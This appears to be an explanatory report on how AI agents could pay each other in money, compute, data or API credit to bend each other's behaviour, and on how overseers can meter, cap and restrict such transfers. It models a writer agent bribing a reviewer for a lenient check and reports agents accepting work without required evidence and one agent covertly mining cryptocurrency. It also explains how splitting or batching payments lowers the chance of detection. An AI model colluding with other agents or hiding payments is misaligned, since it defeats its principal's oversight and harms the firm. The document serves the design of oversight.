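# Compute, data, API credits and model access as currencies between AI agents

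## What it means for one AI agent to pay another

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools, spend resources or send messages to other agents. Organisations now run agents in groups, where one drafts a document, another checks it and a third buys the data they need. Agents in a group can reward each other with money, computing time, prepaid credit for calls to an AI model, access to a tool, a dataset, or some of their own work.

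The person or organisation an agent works for is its principal. The term comes from economics and law, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies both traditions to AI. Economists study principal-agent problems, the drawbacks and trade-offs of delegating work. In common law, agency is the relationship in which one party acts on another's behalf. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) will work as well on agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. The overseer is whoever is responsible for watching and limiting a group of agents, often the principal but sometimes the operator of the platform they run on.

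A side payment is something of value that one agent gives another to change its behaviour, outside what their principals arranged. For example, a writing agent might give a checking agent something in return for a lenient check. A purchasing agent that buys a dataset because its firm told it to is making an ordinary purchase.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes collusion as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not, though the distinction is less clear for agents that communicate very differently from humans. Agents whose interests already coincide can collude without payment. Side payments matter when one agent would gain from breaking the rules and the other would lose by helping, because they transfer part of the gain to the agent that would otherwise refuse.

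Current models accept each other's work without the required evidence under some conditions. In an exploratory part of *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents running on GPT-6-Luna were supposed to have a log before accepting a partner's verdict. Agents with a history of collusion accepted 50 of 60 verdicts without the log, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh agents. But the colluding agents truthfully told an auditor that the log had not arrived, and they accepted work in only 2 of 27 episodes after a warning that it might be wrong.

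### The deal condition

Take a firm that prepares market reports for clients and runs six agents: a writer, a reviewer, a researcher, a data analyst, a programmer and a purchaser. Between them they can draw on:

- a wallet with $200 in stablecoins (cryptocurrency whose issuer holds its price at that of an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar);
- $3,000 a month of API credit, which pays for calls to AI models over the internet;
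- eight GPUs, the processors that run AI workloads;
- tool connectors, through which agents operate email, databases and other software;
- the clients' datasets.

The reviewer has to check each report before it goes out. The writer gains G = $20 if the reviewer approves a report without checking it. Doing so leaves the reviewer worse off by C = $5, because the firm rates it on the errors it catches, and the harm to its rating from a missed error outweighs the effort saved. The dollar figures only put both agents' objectives on one scale, so neither agent has to own anything or care about money itself.

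Without a payment the reviewer refuses, since approval brings it nothing and costs it $5. Now let the writer give up something that costs it t dollars. Let k, the transfer efficiency, be the value the recipient gains for each unit of cost to the giver, so that the reviewer receives kt. The writer accepts the deal if t ≤ G. The reviewer accepts if kt ≥ C, or t ≥ C/k. Some payment satisfies both of them exactly when C/k is no larger than G, which gives the deal condition:

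kG ≥ C

With these numbers, k must be at least 5/20, or 0.25. Money has a k close to 1, so any payment between about $5 and $20 benefits both sides, though one side only breaks even at either end of the range. The $200 wallet would buy between 10 and 40 approvals. If half the value is lost in the transfer (k = 0.5), the range narrows to $10–$20. At k = 0.25, only a payment of exactly $20 works, and at any lower k the writer would have to give up more than the approval is worth to it.

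*Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (2021) derives a similar range for a richer setting, in which two agents differ in a hidden trait that economists call their type. The higher-type agent does all the work and passes a fraction of its pay to the other. That fraction has a lower and an upper bound, and collusion is rational only if some value satisfies both.

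### Adding the risk of detection

Suppose that the overseer detects such a deal with probability q and imposes a penalty F on each side. For an AI agent the penalty might be a smaller budget, narrower permissions or a lower score in training. The writer now accepts only if t ≤ G − qF, and the reviewer only if kt ≥ C + qF. Putting the two together:

k(G − qF) ≥ C + qF

With q = 0.5 and F = $10, the expected penalty is $5 on each side. The condition becomes 15k ≥ 10, so k must be at least 0.67. The table keeps F at $10 and varies q, the chance of detection.

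| Chance of detection (q) | Lowest k at which a deal works | Payments both sides accept at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | $5.00 to $20.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | $7.50 to $17.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | $10.00 to $15.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | $12.50 only |
| 1 | 1.50 | none |

Each agent faces the expected penalty, qF, so a deal in money is no longer worth making once qF exceeds $7.50, half of the $15 that the two would gain jointly.

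So far the writer keeps its approval even when the overseer detects the deal. If the overseer also cancels the approval, the writer gets its $20 only with probability 1 − q. The condition becomes k((1 − q)G − qF) ≥ C + qF, and with the same numbers k must reach 2. Undoing the bought decision triples the threshold without any increase in surveillance. (This assumes that the payment stays with the reviewer and that its $5 cost is already sunk.)

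All of this depends on the agent having F to lose. An agent that shuts down after a single task may have no later budget or score at stake, in which case F is close to zero and the threshold moves back towards 0.25. Cancelling the approval still works on such an agent if the overseer acts before the task ends.

### Why k can exceed 1

A resource is rival if giving it away leaves the giver with less, as with a dollar, a GPU-hour or a unit of API credit. A dataset or a working prompt is copyable, so the giver still has it afterwards.

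Giving away a copyable resource costs the giver almost nothing, so k can be enormous. It can also be high for a rival resource that is idle. If the programmer has no job to run tonight, lending a GPU-hour might cost it the equivalent of ten cents and save the analyst $2, which makes k equal to 20. If jobs are queued tomorrow, lending the same GPU-hour might cost the programmer $3, and k would fall to 0.67. Because k depends on the particular transfer and when it happens, an overseer cannot assign a single value to each resource. And because k can be so large for copied data, a $10 penalty with certain detection, which rules out any deal in money in the table above, would not rule out a deal in copied data.

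The deal condition assumes that the writer can always give a little more of the resource, but a dataset often comes whole, which limits the payment even when k is high. If a copy is worth V to the reviewer, the deal also needs V to be at least C + qF. If C + qF is $5, a dataset worth $3 to the reviewer will not buy the approval, even though it costs the writer nothing.

The cost in k is the cost to the agent, and the firm's cost can be far larger. A writer agent that copies a client's dataset to the reviewer loses nothing by the agents' own accounting, but the firm may have broken a contract. Similarly, an agent gives up almost nothing when it transfers API credit in the last week before the credit expires, although the firm paid full price for it.

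### What economic theory says about side payments

The idea that hidden transfers spoil supervision is old in economics. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal version 1986) studied an organisation with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and a productive agent. In its main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the supervisor samples them and reports to the principal, who sees only that the worker delivered.

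If the principal can observe every transfer, she can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the report. If the supervisor and worker can pay each other in secret, they will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total from the principal and split it. In the extreme case, the supervisor's reports become worthless and the principal does better not to hire one. Tirole notes that this extreme is a special case. If the principal can observe some outcome that varies with true quality, she can tie the supervisor's pay to it. For the firm with six agents, such an outcome might be client complaints, or errors found in a later spot check.

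Tirole models the transfers as money for convenience but expects most of them to take another form, because a cash payment is conspicuous and can serve as evidence. For example, workers spare their foreman strikes and complaints, and defence contractors give jobs to the civil servants they used to deal with. Some of these transfers are made openly and still prove nothing, since the contractor can always claim to have hired the official for his talent. A loan of GPU time from one AI agent to another can likewise be a bribe or ordinary teamwork, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

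He also discusses remedies. The principal can forbid monetary transfers, though non-monetary ones are harder to curb. She can move supervisors between agents often, because repeated dealings enforce unwritten bargains and so allow favours to work as payment. Or she can take discretion away and run the organisation by fixed rules, which means ignoring what the supervisor knows.

Later theory made the loss that k measures explicit. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) credits Tirole's 1992 work with the model that simply assumes a cost for side deals. It then derives such costs from the 1986 model, in which the supervisor is risk-averse, and finds that they depend on the stakes and on the colluders' attitudes to risk. Using a single k for all deals is therefore a simplification, more useful for ranking resources than for predicting whether a particular bargain will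 happen.

The writer's bargain is closest to a type of collusion that Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, where the agent pays the supervisor beforehand not to look. In the standard model, the supervisor agrees to misreport something after finding it. The paper shows that the principal can ignore the added type if supervision is likely to generate information at a low cost. This is mildly reassuring for a firm whose reviewer can check a report in seconds, but it doesn't help when a proper check takes hours.

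Private trade between agents can help the principal. If the programmer lends idle GPUs to an analyst with a late report, the firm gains. In *Regulating trade among agents*, Holmström and Milgrom (1990) asked when a principal should allow such trade, and the answer depends on what the agents know about each other. If they can base a deal only on results that the principal also sees, she could have offered the same terms herself, so their trade adds nothing for her and may undo the incentives she set. For example, two agents that agree to pool their bonuses each have less reason to work.

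If, however, the agents can observe each other's effort and she cannot, a deal between them can reward effort directly, which her own contracts cannot do. She may then gain by giving them a joint target and leaving the rest to them. The case for this is weaker when luck affects both agents alike, because she could then learn a good deal about their effort by comparing their results, unless they agree to slacken together. For the six agents, this suggests tolerating trades among those that share a deadline and being suspicious of any trade between an agent and its checker.

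### Payments between learning agents

Tirole's colluders are people who understand the bargain they make. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (earlier titled *Paying to Do Better*), studied learning algorithms that play the same game repeatedly for their users. Each user first chooses a payment policy, which sets how much her agent pays each other agent after a round, based on what every agent did in that round. The agents then play and learn, counting payments as part of their score. The only general assumption about the agents is that they are no-regret learners, meaning that over the long run each does about as well on average as if it had always chosen the single action that was best in hindsight.

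Kolumbus and colleagues open with a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both learn to defect and each gets 1/3 per round. If user 1 has her agent pay slightly more than 1/3 whenever agent 2 cooperates, agent 2 learns to cooperate while agent 1 keeps defecting. Agent 1 then ends up with just under 5/3 per round and agent 2 with just over 1/3. In the terms used above, agent 2 gives up C = 1/3 by cooperating, and user 1 gains G = 5/3 before the payment. The payments in the paper are in money, which passes without loss, but the deal would still benefit both sides at any k above 0.2.

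The auction results are more striking. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Say that bidder 1 values the item at $10 and bidder 2 at $8; with truthful bids the seller receives $8. User 1 can bring the price down to zero with a policy in two parts:

1. Whenever her agent bids its true value, it pays a few cents to each rival that bids zero.
2. Whenever her agent bids anything other than its true value, it pays its rivals a ruinous sum.

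The threat in the second part is against her own agent, which learns to bid $10 every time and so, in the long run, almost never has to pay the large sum. The rivals can no longer win at a profit, so the few cents make zero their best bid. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this works for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ, and that no user can do more than marginally better by changing her policy. The seller's revenue falls to practically nothing once the agents have learned. (Even without payments, learning agents show some tacit collusion in these auctions, so $8 overstates what the seller would otherwise have received.) Because a rival that cannot win gives up nothing by bidding zero, C is practically nil, and a resource with a very low k would work as well as money.

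In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, the low bidder can let the winner bid less by lowering her own bid, and the payment for doing so has to be substantial. This result covers a narrower class of "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action that has clearly done worse on average so far. With two bidders, if only the user with the higher valuation makes payments, she does best when her agent pays the other bidder half of that bidder's valuation each time it bids zero. If the two values are 1 and 0.5, her average payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 and the other user's from 0 to 0.25, while the seller's revenue falls to less than half its previous level. Simulations of 100,000 auctions with a standard learning algorithm came close to these predictions. With more than two bidders, the proof establishes only that users have an incentive to start paying, not where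 the payments end up.

Kolumbus and colleagues show that in a broad range of games beyond auctions, a situation in which nobody pays is unstable because at least one user gains by starting to pay. In two-player games, every equilibrium with payments leaves both players at least as well off as before. Outsiders, such as the seller in the auctions, have no such guarantee. The firm is in the seller's position when its writer and reviewer make a deal.

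The parallel is limited because the users in these games choose the payments themselves and profit from them, whereas the writer and the reviewer share a principal who wants no such payment. The proofs also concern long-run averages, and they assume that users know the whole game and that payment policies stay fixed while the agents learn. An agent built on a language model can propose a bargain in one message and carry it out in the next, with no learning in between. The result about incentives is therefore more likely to hold for such agents than the result about where play settles.

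### What can serve as payment

Money serves as a medium of exchange, which people accept because they can pass it on; a unit of account, in which they can state every price; and a store of value, which keeps until someone needs it. The stablecoin wallet serves all three purposes for the six agents. API credit serves them less well because, although it has a dollar price and nearly every agent has a use for it, it may expire and may not be transferable.

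Agents without money have to barter, and barter works only if each side has what the other wants when the other wants it. Economists call this the double coincidence of wants. If the writer can offer only GPU-hours and the reviewer runs no GPU jobs, k is zero for that pair, even if the programmer would have valued those hours highly. A third agent could make the trade possible by taking the GPU-hours and giving the reviewer something useful. That requires more messages and another participant that might refuse, and it gives the overseer more to notice.

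Four questions decide how well a resource works as payment and what an overseer can do about it.

- Is it fungible? A fungible resource is interchangeable: one unit is as good as another, to any recipient.
- Is it observable? A transfer is observable if it leaves a record from which the overseer can tell who gave what to whom.
- Can the overseer meter it, that is, count how much of it each agent uses or hands over?
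- Can the overseer restrict it, by capping, blocking or revoking a transfer?

The answers affect the deal condition. Fungibility keeps k from falling sharply when the recipient has no use for a particular item. Observability raises q. A cap limits t directly. If the writer can transfer at most $4 of value at k = 1, it cannot cover the reviewer's $5 in a single payment. Metering gives the overseer the numbers needed to set the cap and notice changes. Restricting one resource can also backfire. The agents may switch to paying in another, which is called displacement, and the new resource may be harder to observe.

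Metering can accurately count an agent's spending without making its payments to other agents observable. Many firms route all calls to models or tools through a gateway, a server that can log and limit them. The gateway can count the writer's API use to the cent. If the writer spends some of that credit on a job that the reviewer needed done, the count is still correct, but the overseer has no record of a transfer.

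An API key is usually a bearer credential, meaning it works for whoever holds it, so one agent can give another access to its credit by pasting the key into a message. Both agents then draw on the same balance, and credit that one spends is no longer available to the other. Revoking the key cuts off everyone who uses it, including legitimate users, which is a good reason to issue each agent its own key.

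An account-bound resource works only through the account that received it, so an agent can't formally transfer it to another agent, even by sharing an API key. The agent can still use its own credits or permissions on the other's behalf, which is called proxy use. For example, a writing agent can run a reviewing agent's queries from its own account and send back the answers, which gives the reviewing agent something of value without moving a balance between accounts.

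## Tracking and capping payments in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people and programs transfer over a blockchain, a usually public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Each balance belongs to an address. Wallet software holds the private key, a secret number used to authorise payments from that address. An AI agent with access to a funded wallet can pay anyone who has an address, and agents mostly pay in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the US company Circle.

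Stablecoin payments lose very little value to fees, even when they are tiny. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?* puts the cost of settlement at $0.0001 on cheaper blockchains, compared with a fixed fee of about 30 cents for a card payment. If the writer in the six-agent firm paid the reviewer 5 cents by card, it would spend 35 cents, so k would be about 0.14. With stablecoins, k would be above 0.99. The difference is small for a $5 payment (k is 0.94 by card), but stablecoins make it worthwhile to pay for favours worth only a few cents, such as the zero bids in the auctions that Kolumbus and colleagues studied.

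### How an x402 payment works

x402 is an open standard for paying within a web request. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a status code that has been part of HTTP, the protocol of the web, since the 1990s but that hardly anyone used. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created x402 and in 2026 handed it to a foundation whose members include Visa and Mastercard. The documentation of Base, a blockchain that many of these payments run on, and Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* describe the same basic sequence:

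1. **Request.** The agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. **Price.** The server replies "402 Payment Required" and states the amount, the token, the network and the address to pay. It can list several options.
3. **Signed payment.** The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. **Verification.** The server checks the payment, usually through a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the server's behalf.
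5. **Settlement.** The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
6. **Delivery.** The server returns the forecast with a receipt.

This takes seconds and requires no account, API key or human approval, although Cloudflare's software can prompt a person to confirm the payment.

Agents can also sell through x402. Base's documentation shows developers how to make an agent that charges other agents $0.01 per request for market data. So a payment between agents may be an ordinary purchase, and $5 from the writer to the reviewer could look like a payment for data. Agents can also send each other USDC directly, without x402 or a web request.

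### How much agents pay

Several organisations have counted x402 payments. Harvey, writing for the trading firm Keyrock, reports 176 million payments worth $73 million. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?* for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, found 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, excluding tests and wash trades, in which people trade with themselves to inflate the volume. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports a count for the Base blockchain alone, from September 2025 to June 2026.

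| Count | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Hodge | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| EconoTimes (Base only) | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Visa (without tests and wash trades) | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

The averages are higher than the usual payment. Harvey puts the median between 1 and 10 cents, with 76% of payments below 30 cents. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes typical purchases as developer tools, such as web scraping at a cent per query. A $5 payment for an approval would stand out among these, but the same amount split into fifty 10-cent payments might not.

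USDC is by far the most common currency. It accounts for 98.6% of payments in Harvey's figures and 99.6% of the value in Hodge's.

Much of this money isn't trade between agents. Bloomberg reported $24 million of agent payments in 30 days, citing the x402 website, but according to a16z crypto, blockchain data showed about $3 million for the same period, and less without wash trades. In the Base count reported by EconoTimes, researchers classified 21.2% of settlements as fictitious and another 63.8% as transfers within groups of linked wallets, some of which may be genuine business. They could trace only $187,861 to services in a public catalogue, and put the upper limit on independent activity at $20.3 million. Inflating the count is cheap because facilitators pay the transaction fees.

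Hodge tried to estimate how much of the payment volume came from agents. He removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. His looser test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, assuming that an agent tries different services while a script keeps paying the same price. A stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents account for 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining volume, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that he may have missed agents that keep paying one service the same price.

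His filters suit someone measuring a market, but an overseer looking for side payments would want to keep much of what they remove. The filters exclude sellers with fewer than ten buyers, and a reviewer that takes money from a single writer is such a seller.

### What the public ledger shows

The blockchain records the amount, the token, the time and the two addresses for each transfer. Entries are nearly impossible to change afterwards. An overseer who knows an agent's address can add up its spending without relying on the agent's own reports.

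The ledger doesn't show who controls an address or whether the controller is an agent. Hodge points out that a scheduled script and an agent leave identical records. The ledger also doesn't show what a payment was for. Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Free-Riding in the AI Economy* that the signature in x402 commits money to a seller's address, not to a particular resource. A settlement record can't prove that the seller delivered anything, either.

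ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, addresses part of the identity problem by providing public registries where owners can declare that an address belongs to their agent. But registration is voluntary, and Hodge reports that the claims are unverified and that most participants don't make them.

A firm that issues wallets to its agents can keep a private list of which agent has which address, so it doesn't need a public registry for those wallets. Recipients are harder to identify because any program can generate a new address without permission. An unfamiliar address might belong to a data supplier, a stranger or another of the firm's agents.

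The overseer should also look at every transfer from a wallet, whether or not it went through x402. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) identifies x402 payments by matching USDC transfers on Base with addresses that known facilitators publish. This is a sensible way to measure x402, but it would miss a direct transfer between two agents.

Batch settlement removes further detail from the blockchain record. Hodge notes that some x402 sellers let buyers settle several purchases in a single payment. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a newer standard from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, has "sessions" in which an agent authorises a spending limit and then makes small payments within it. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* explains that the calls in a session don't each produce a blockchain transaction.

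For example, an agent that makes 200 calls at 2 cents each would leave 200 entries if it settled each call separately. With batch settlement, it might leave a single transfer of $4. The total is still correct, but the overseer can't see the individual prices or match a payment to an approval that happened a minute later. In the deal condition, batching reduces q, the chance of detection, without affecting k.

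The overseer can recover the lost detail by keeping a second log. If all paid requests pass through a gateway, the gateway can record which agent made each request, the price and the response. The overseer can then compare these entries with the blockchain and investigate any transfer that has no matching request.

### Withholding the wallet, or holding it for the agent

An operator can choose not to give an agent a wallet. In the firm with six agents, only the purchaser needs to buy anything, so the other five don't need one. To pay the reviewer in stablecoins, the writer would then have to persuade the purchaser to take part, and the purchaser may refuse or ask for a share.

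Withholding wallets from agents fails if an agent can get cryptocurrency for itself. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions a case in which researchers at Alibaba found that an agent under development had opened covert network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Operators who withhold wallets therefore also need to limit their agents' access to the internet and computing power.

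The operator of a purchasing agent can hold the wallet instead of giving it to the agent. The agent proposes a payment, and a separate service decides whether to sign it. This keeps the private key from the agent, which matters because anyone who has the key can spend the funds and the operator can't revoke it. If the key leaks, the operator can only move the remaining funds to a new address.

Amazon Web Services offers a similar arrangement in its AgentCore product. EconoTimes reports that developers can set a budget and an expiry time for each payment session, and that AgentCore checks proposed payments against the budget before signing them. A per-session budget limits an agent's daily spending only if the operator also limits how many sessions the agent can start.

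Holding both the payer's and the recipient's wallets also makes it easier for the operator to undo a side payment, because it can sign a transfer that sends the money back. But an operator-held wallet gives little protection if the signing service approves everything the agent asks for, so the operator has to give the service rules for what to approve.

### Caps per payment and per day

Circle's wallets for agents let the owner cap how much USDC an agent can move per transaction, day, week and month (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, *I-HITL*, 2026). Operators need more than one of these limits because a cap on each payment doesn't restrict the number of payments. Cloudflare announced wallets with spending controls in August 2026. These controls apply only to single payments, so the application has to control sequences of payments (InfoQ, *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402*, 2026).

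Suppose the purchaser with the $200 wallet makes about 150 data requests each working day at 2 cents each, so it spends $3 a day. The operator sets a cap of $4 a day to allow for busy days. If something starts to drain the wallet on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the firm can lose $1 on Friday and $4 on each of the next three days, or $13 in total. Without the cap, it could lose everything in the wallet.

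The $4 daily cap is less effective against side payments. An approval costs at least $5, so the payer can't buy one in a single day but can spread the payment over two. The cap allows $28 of spending a week, and the firm's own purchases use $15, which leaves $13, enough for two approvals. Adding a weekly cap of $17 leaves only $2, enough for one approval every two and a half weeks. The weekly cap also reduces the possible loss over the weekend to $6: the last $2 for the old week and $4 on Monday.

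An agent could free up more money by buying less data. The overseer would notice this only by checking whether the data had arrived as well as how much the agent had spent from the wallet.

A cap on each payment can deter a deal by forcing the payer to split it up, since every transfer is another chance for the overseer to notice. Suppose that each transfer has a 5% chance of detection, independent of the others, and that the penalty is again $10 on each side. The chance of detecting a deal with n payments is then:

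q = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With a cap of $1, the writer can pay the reviewer enough in nine payments. The chance of detection is then 37%, so the reviewer requires $8.70, which is $5 plus an expected penalty of $3.70. The writer pays $9 and would have been willing to pay up to $16.30.

With a cap of 10 cents per payment, the deal fails. The writer needs 50 payments to reach $5, and by then the chance of detection is 92%. At this penalty, deals in money stop being worthwhile when that chance exceeds 75%.

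A 10-cent cap would still permit the firm's 2-cent data requests. But the calculation assumes a 5% chance of noticing each extra payment. If the overseer can't tell these payments from ordinary requests, that chance may be close to zero, and a lower cap would achieve very little.

Caps also depend on the software that enforces them. The security firm V12 found 25 flaws in the code that developers use for x402, including three that it rated critical, according to The Hacker News article *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token Balances* (2026). One critical flaw was in the default client, which pays on an agent's behalf. The client accepted the first payment option on the server's list and set no limit on the amount. If the agent signed payments automatically and the developer hadn't added a limit, a hostile server could charge the wallet's full balance.

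The x402 Foundation fixed the three critical flaws on 18 August, two months before V12 described them publicly. The new releases cap each payment at $1 by default and allow only dollar stablecoins that the software recognises. Neither V12 nor the foundation has reported any attacks.

Operators who use x402 should check that they have these releases. The foundation published no security advisories for the three flaws, and The Hacker News found that two standard sources of vulnerability warnings did not flag the older versions. Operators also need a limit on total spending, because 200 payments of $1 would still empty the wallet.

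Finally, a cap fails if the agent can raise it. Breckenridge and colleagues show that this can happen when the agent can access the channel a person uses to approve changes, so the person should approve them on a device that the agent can't reach.

### Lists of permitted recipients

An allowlist restricts a wallet to paying only the addresses on the list. If the purchaser's list contains only the firm's five data suppliers, the purchaser can't pay the reviewer directly, whatever the cap. A blocklist, which contains forbidden addresses, is much weaker because new addresses are free to create.

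Someone has to maintain an allowlist, and it prevents an agent from buying from a seller it has never dealt with before, which is one of the attractions of x402. A firm might instead let its agent spend up to the full cap with regular suppliers and up to a few cents a day with new sellers.

An allowlist also can't control what happens after the payment arrives. A permitted supplier might pay the reviewer for something, or might be a service that another of the firm's agents runs. The operator should check who owns each address before adding it to the list.

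The remaining two critical flaws in x402 involved wallets signing things other than payments. One let a hostile server obtain an agent's signature on a login message for a different website. In the other, one version of the facilitator software accepted token approvals on the Solana blockchain as completed payments. An approval lets another account spend tokens later but moves none at the time, so a seller could deliver a service and receive nothing. Operators should therefore restrict the types of message a wallet can sign, and sellers should check that the money has arrived.

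The problem with facilitators affects more than one version of the software. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) evaluated 15 facilitators and found 49 violations of its security rules and 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to a summary in Four Pillars' *Centralized responsibility is all x402 needs*. The facilitators have fixed some of these and are working on the rest.

A valid payment signature can permit more than the principal intended. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) compares a mandate (what the principal has authorised) with everything others could do with the signed object. The two match only if the signature limits the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. For example, if the purchaser signs a payment with no expiry date, someone could carry it out weeks later, after the operator has withdrawn permission. The paper includes a program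 that checks these limits in microseconds, so an operator could run it before every signature.

### Freezing by the issuer

The controls so far apply to the payer's wallet, but a stablecoin's issuer can also act on the recipient. Marino and Juels note that the programs behind stablecoins let issuers block addresses and freeze or confiscate the funds there. Nobody has this power over bitcoin. Because nearly all x402 payments use USDC, the company that issues it could in principle block almost any recipient.

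US law supports this through the GENIUS Act, a 2025 federal law on stablecoins that requires issuers to be technically able to freeze tokens and to comply with lawful orders to do so. However, Harvey points out that neither the Act nor the EU's rules on crypto-assets and AI address autonomous payments between machines.

Freezing is of little use against small side payments. A firm that discovers a $5 payment for an approval would have to persuade the issuer to freeze the address or get an order from a court or agency, and either would cost far more than $5. An x402 payment settles in seconds, so the recipient may also have moved the money before anyone asks for a freeze. Freezing an address also blocks its legitimate payments. It is more useful against large thefts, or against an address that many agents use for side payments.

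Agents could also switch to another token. Dune reports that x402 now supports every token in the ERC-20 format, the usual one on Ethereum, and many of those tokens have no issuer who can freeze them. The August releases make switching harder for operators' own agents because the default settings allow only recognised dollar stablecoins.

### Is cryptocurrency harder to police than other resources?

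Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes AI agents dangerous in ways that ordinary money does not. They start from four properties of blockchains:

- No bank stands between the payer and the recipient, so there is usually nobody who can halt a payment.
- Nobody can reverse a payment after it settles.
- Addresses don't reveal their owners.
- Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, can pay out automatically, so the parties don't need to trust each other.

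Agents add further problems because they make mistakes, may pursue goals that their developers didn't intend, and can act on a large scale. Marino and Juels conclude that harmful agents with cryptocurrency would be hard to stop, hard to identify and better able to recruit helpers.

Their main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its holdings however it likes. The agent creates a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, and it may keep taking victims' money after the agent has shut down. The real incidents they cite are smaller but show how hard mistakes are to undo. One agent meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another sent $100,000 to an attacker who had tricked it.

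Smart contracts could also help agents make side payments, which would weaken Tirole's remedy of moving supervisors between agents often. Even a writer and a reviewer that will never meet again could use a contract that holds the writer's money and releases it when the reviewer approves the report. However, the approval happens inside the firm and not on the blockchain, so some system would have to report it to the contract. An operator can prevent these payments by controlling which systems report approvals to the outside world.

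One counterargument is that stablecoins leave far better evidence than most things agents could exchange. No public ledger records lent GPU time, copied datasets or lenient reviews. Marino and Juels accept that transparency can undermine pseudonymity, that exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money, and that issuers can freeze stablecoins. They say these constraints would make the harms milder, and they rely on them in several of their proposals, including spending limits, wallets that need a second signature from a person or a more trusted agent, and human approval for unusual transactions.

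They also note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite the issuers' powers, and that users can choose issuers or exchanges with weaker checks. The reliance on USDC may not last. Harvey regards it as a vulnerability for the whole system because so much depends on one company's reserves and legal position.

The disagreement matters less for a firm that issues its agents' wallets, because it can refuse a payment before it happens and already knows which agent made each request. Marino and Juels are more persuasive about agents that hold their own keys, where an overseer may be able to see payments without knowing whom to hold responsible. Most of the six agents' spending power is in API credit, since the firm's monthly credit is worth 15 times as much as its wallet.

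## Metering API credits and access to models

Providers deduct API credit for each call to a model based on the number of tokens the model reads and writes. These tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words, and are unrelated to cryptocurrency tokens. The tokens a model reads (input) cost less than the tokens it writes (output).

### What a series of calls costs

Suppose a model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An agent works through a long document in 100 calls, each with 20,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output, so it uses 2 million input tokens and 300,000 output tokens:

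2 × $4 + 0.3 × $20 = $14

Each call therefore costs 14 cents. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the official price of OpenAI's GPT-5 as $1.25 for input and $10 for output. At that price, the same series would cost $5.50. Because prices differ this much between models, an overseer who only counts tokens can't tell how much value an agent has used. The meter should convert each call to dollars at the price of the model that answered it.

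New customers of OpenAI's API pay in advance, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, and the balance falls as they make calls. OpenAI sets a minimum purchase of $5 and limits how much an account can hold based on the customer's usage and payment history. Customers can set the balance to top up automatically when it runs low, as they can with Anthropic and OpenRouter. With automatic top-ups on, a prepaid balance no longer limits what a group of agents can spend.

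Providers also set rate limits, which cap the number of requests or tokens per minute. These limits slow spending but don't cap the total. At 20 calls a minute and 14 cents a call, an agent would use up the firm's $3,000 of monthly credit in about 18 hours.

The provider uses the API key, a secret string that the agent's software sends with every call, to determine whom to charge. If all six agents use the same key, the bill shows one total for the firm, so the overseer can't tell how much each agent spent.

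### What the providers' terms allow

Providers forbid customers from passing credit on to others. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* forbid selling, giving away, trading or transferring credit. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) let only the account holder use the credit. OpenRouter sells access to many providers' models through one account, and its *Terms of Service* forbid transferring credit between accounts.

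| Provider | Can customers transfer credit? | When does it expire? | Can customers get a refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | After one year, unless otherwise specified at purchase | Only where the law requires it |
| Anthropic | No | After one year, or when the account closes | No |
| OpenRouter | No | OpenRouter may cancel it after 365 days | Within 24 hours of purchase or when the account closes, with exceptions |

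OpenAI can cancel a customer's credits or suspend their account if they try to transfer the credits. This penalizes the agent's principal, so it deters the agent only if the agent cares about keeping the account open.

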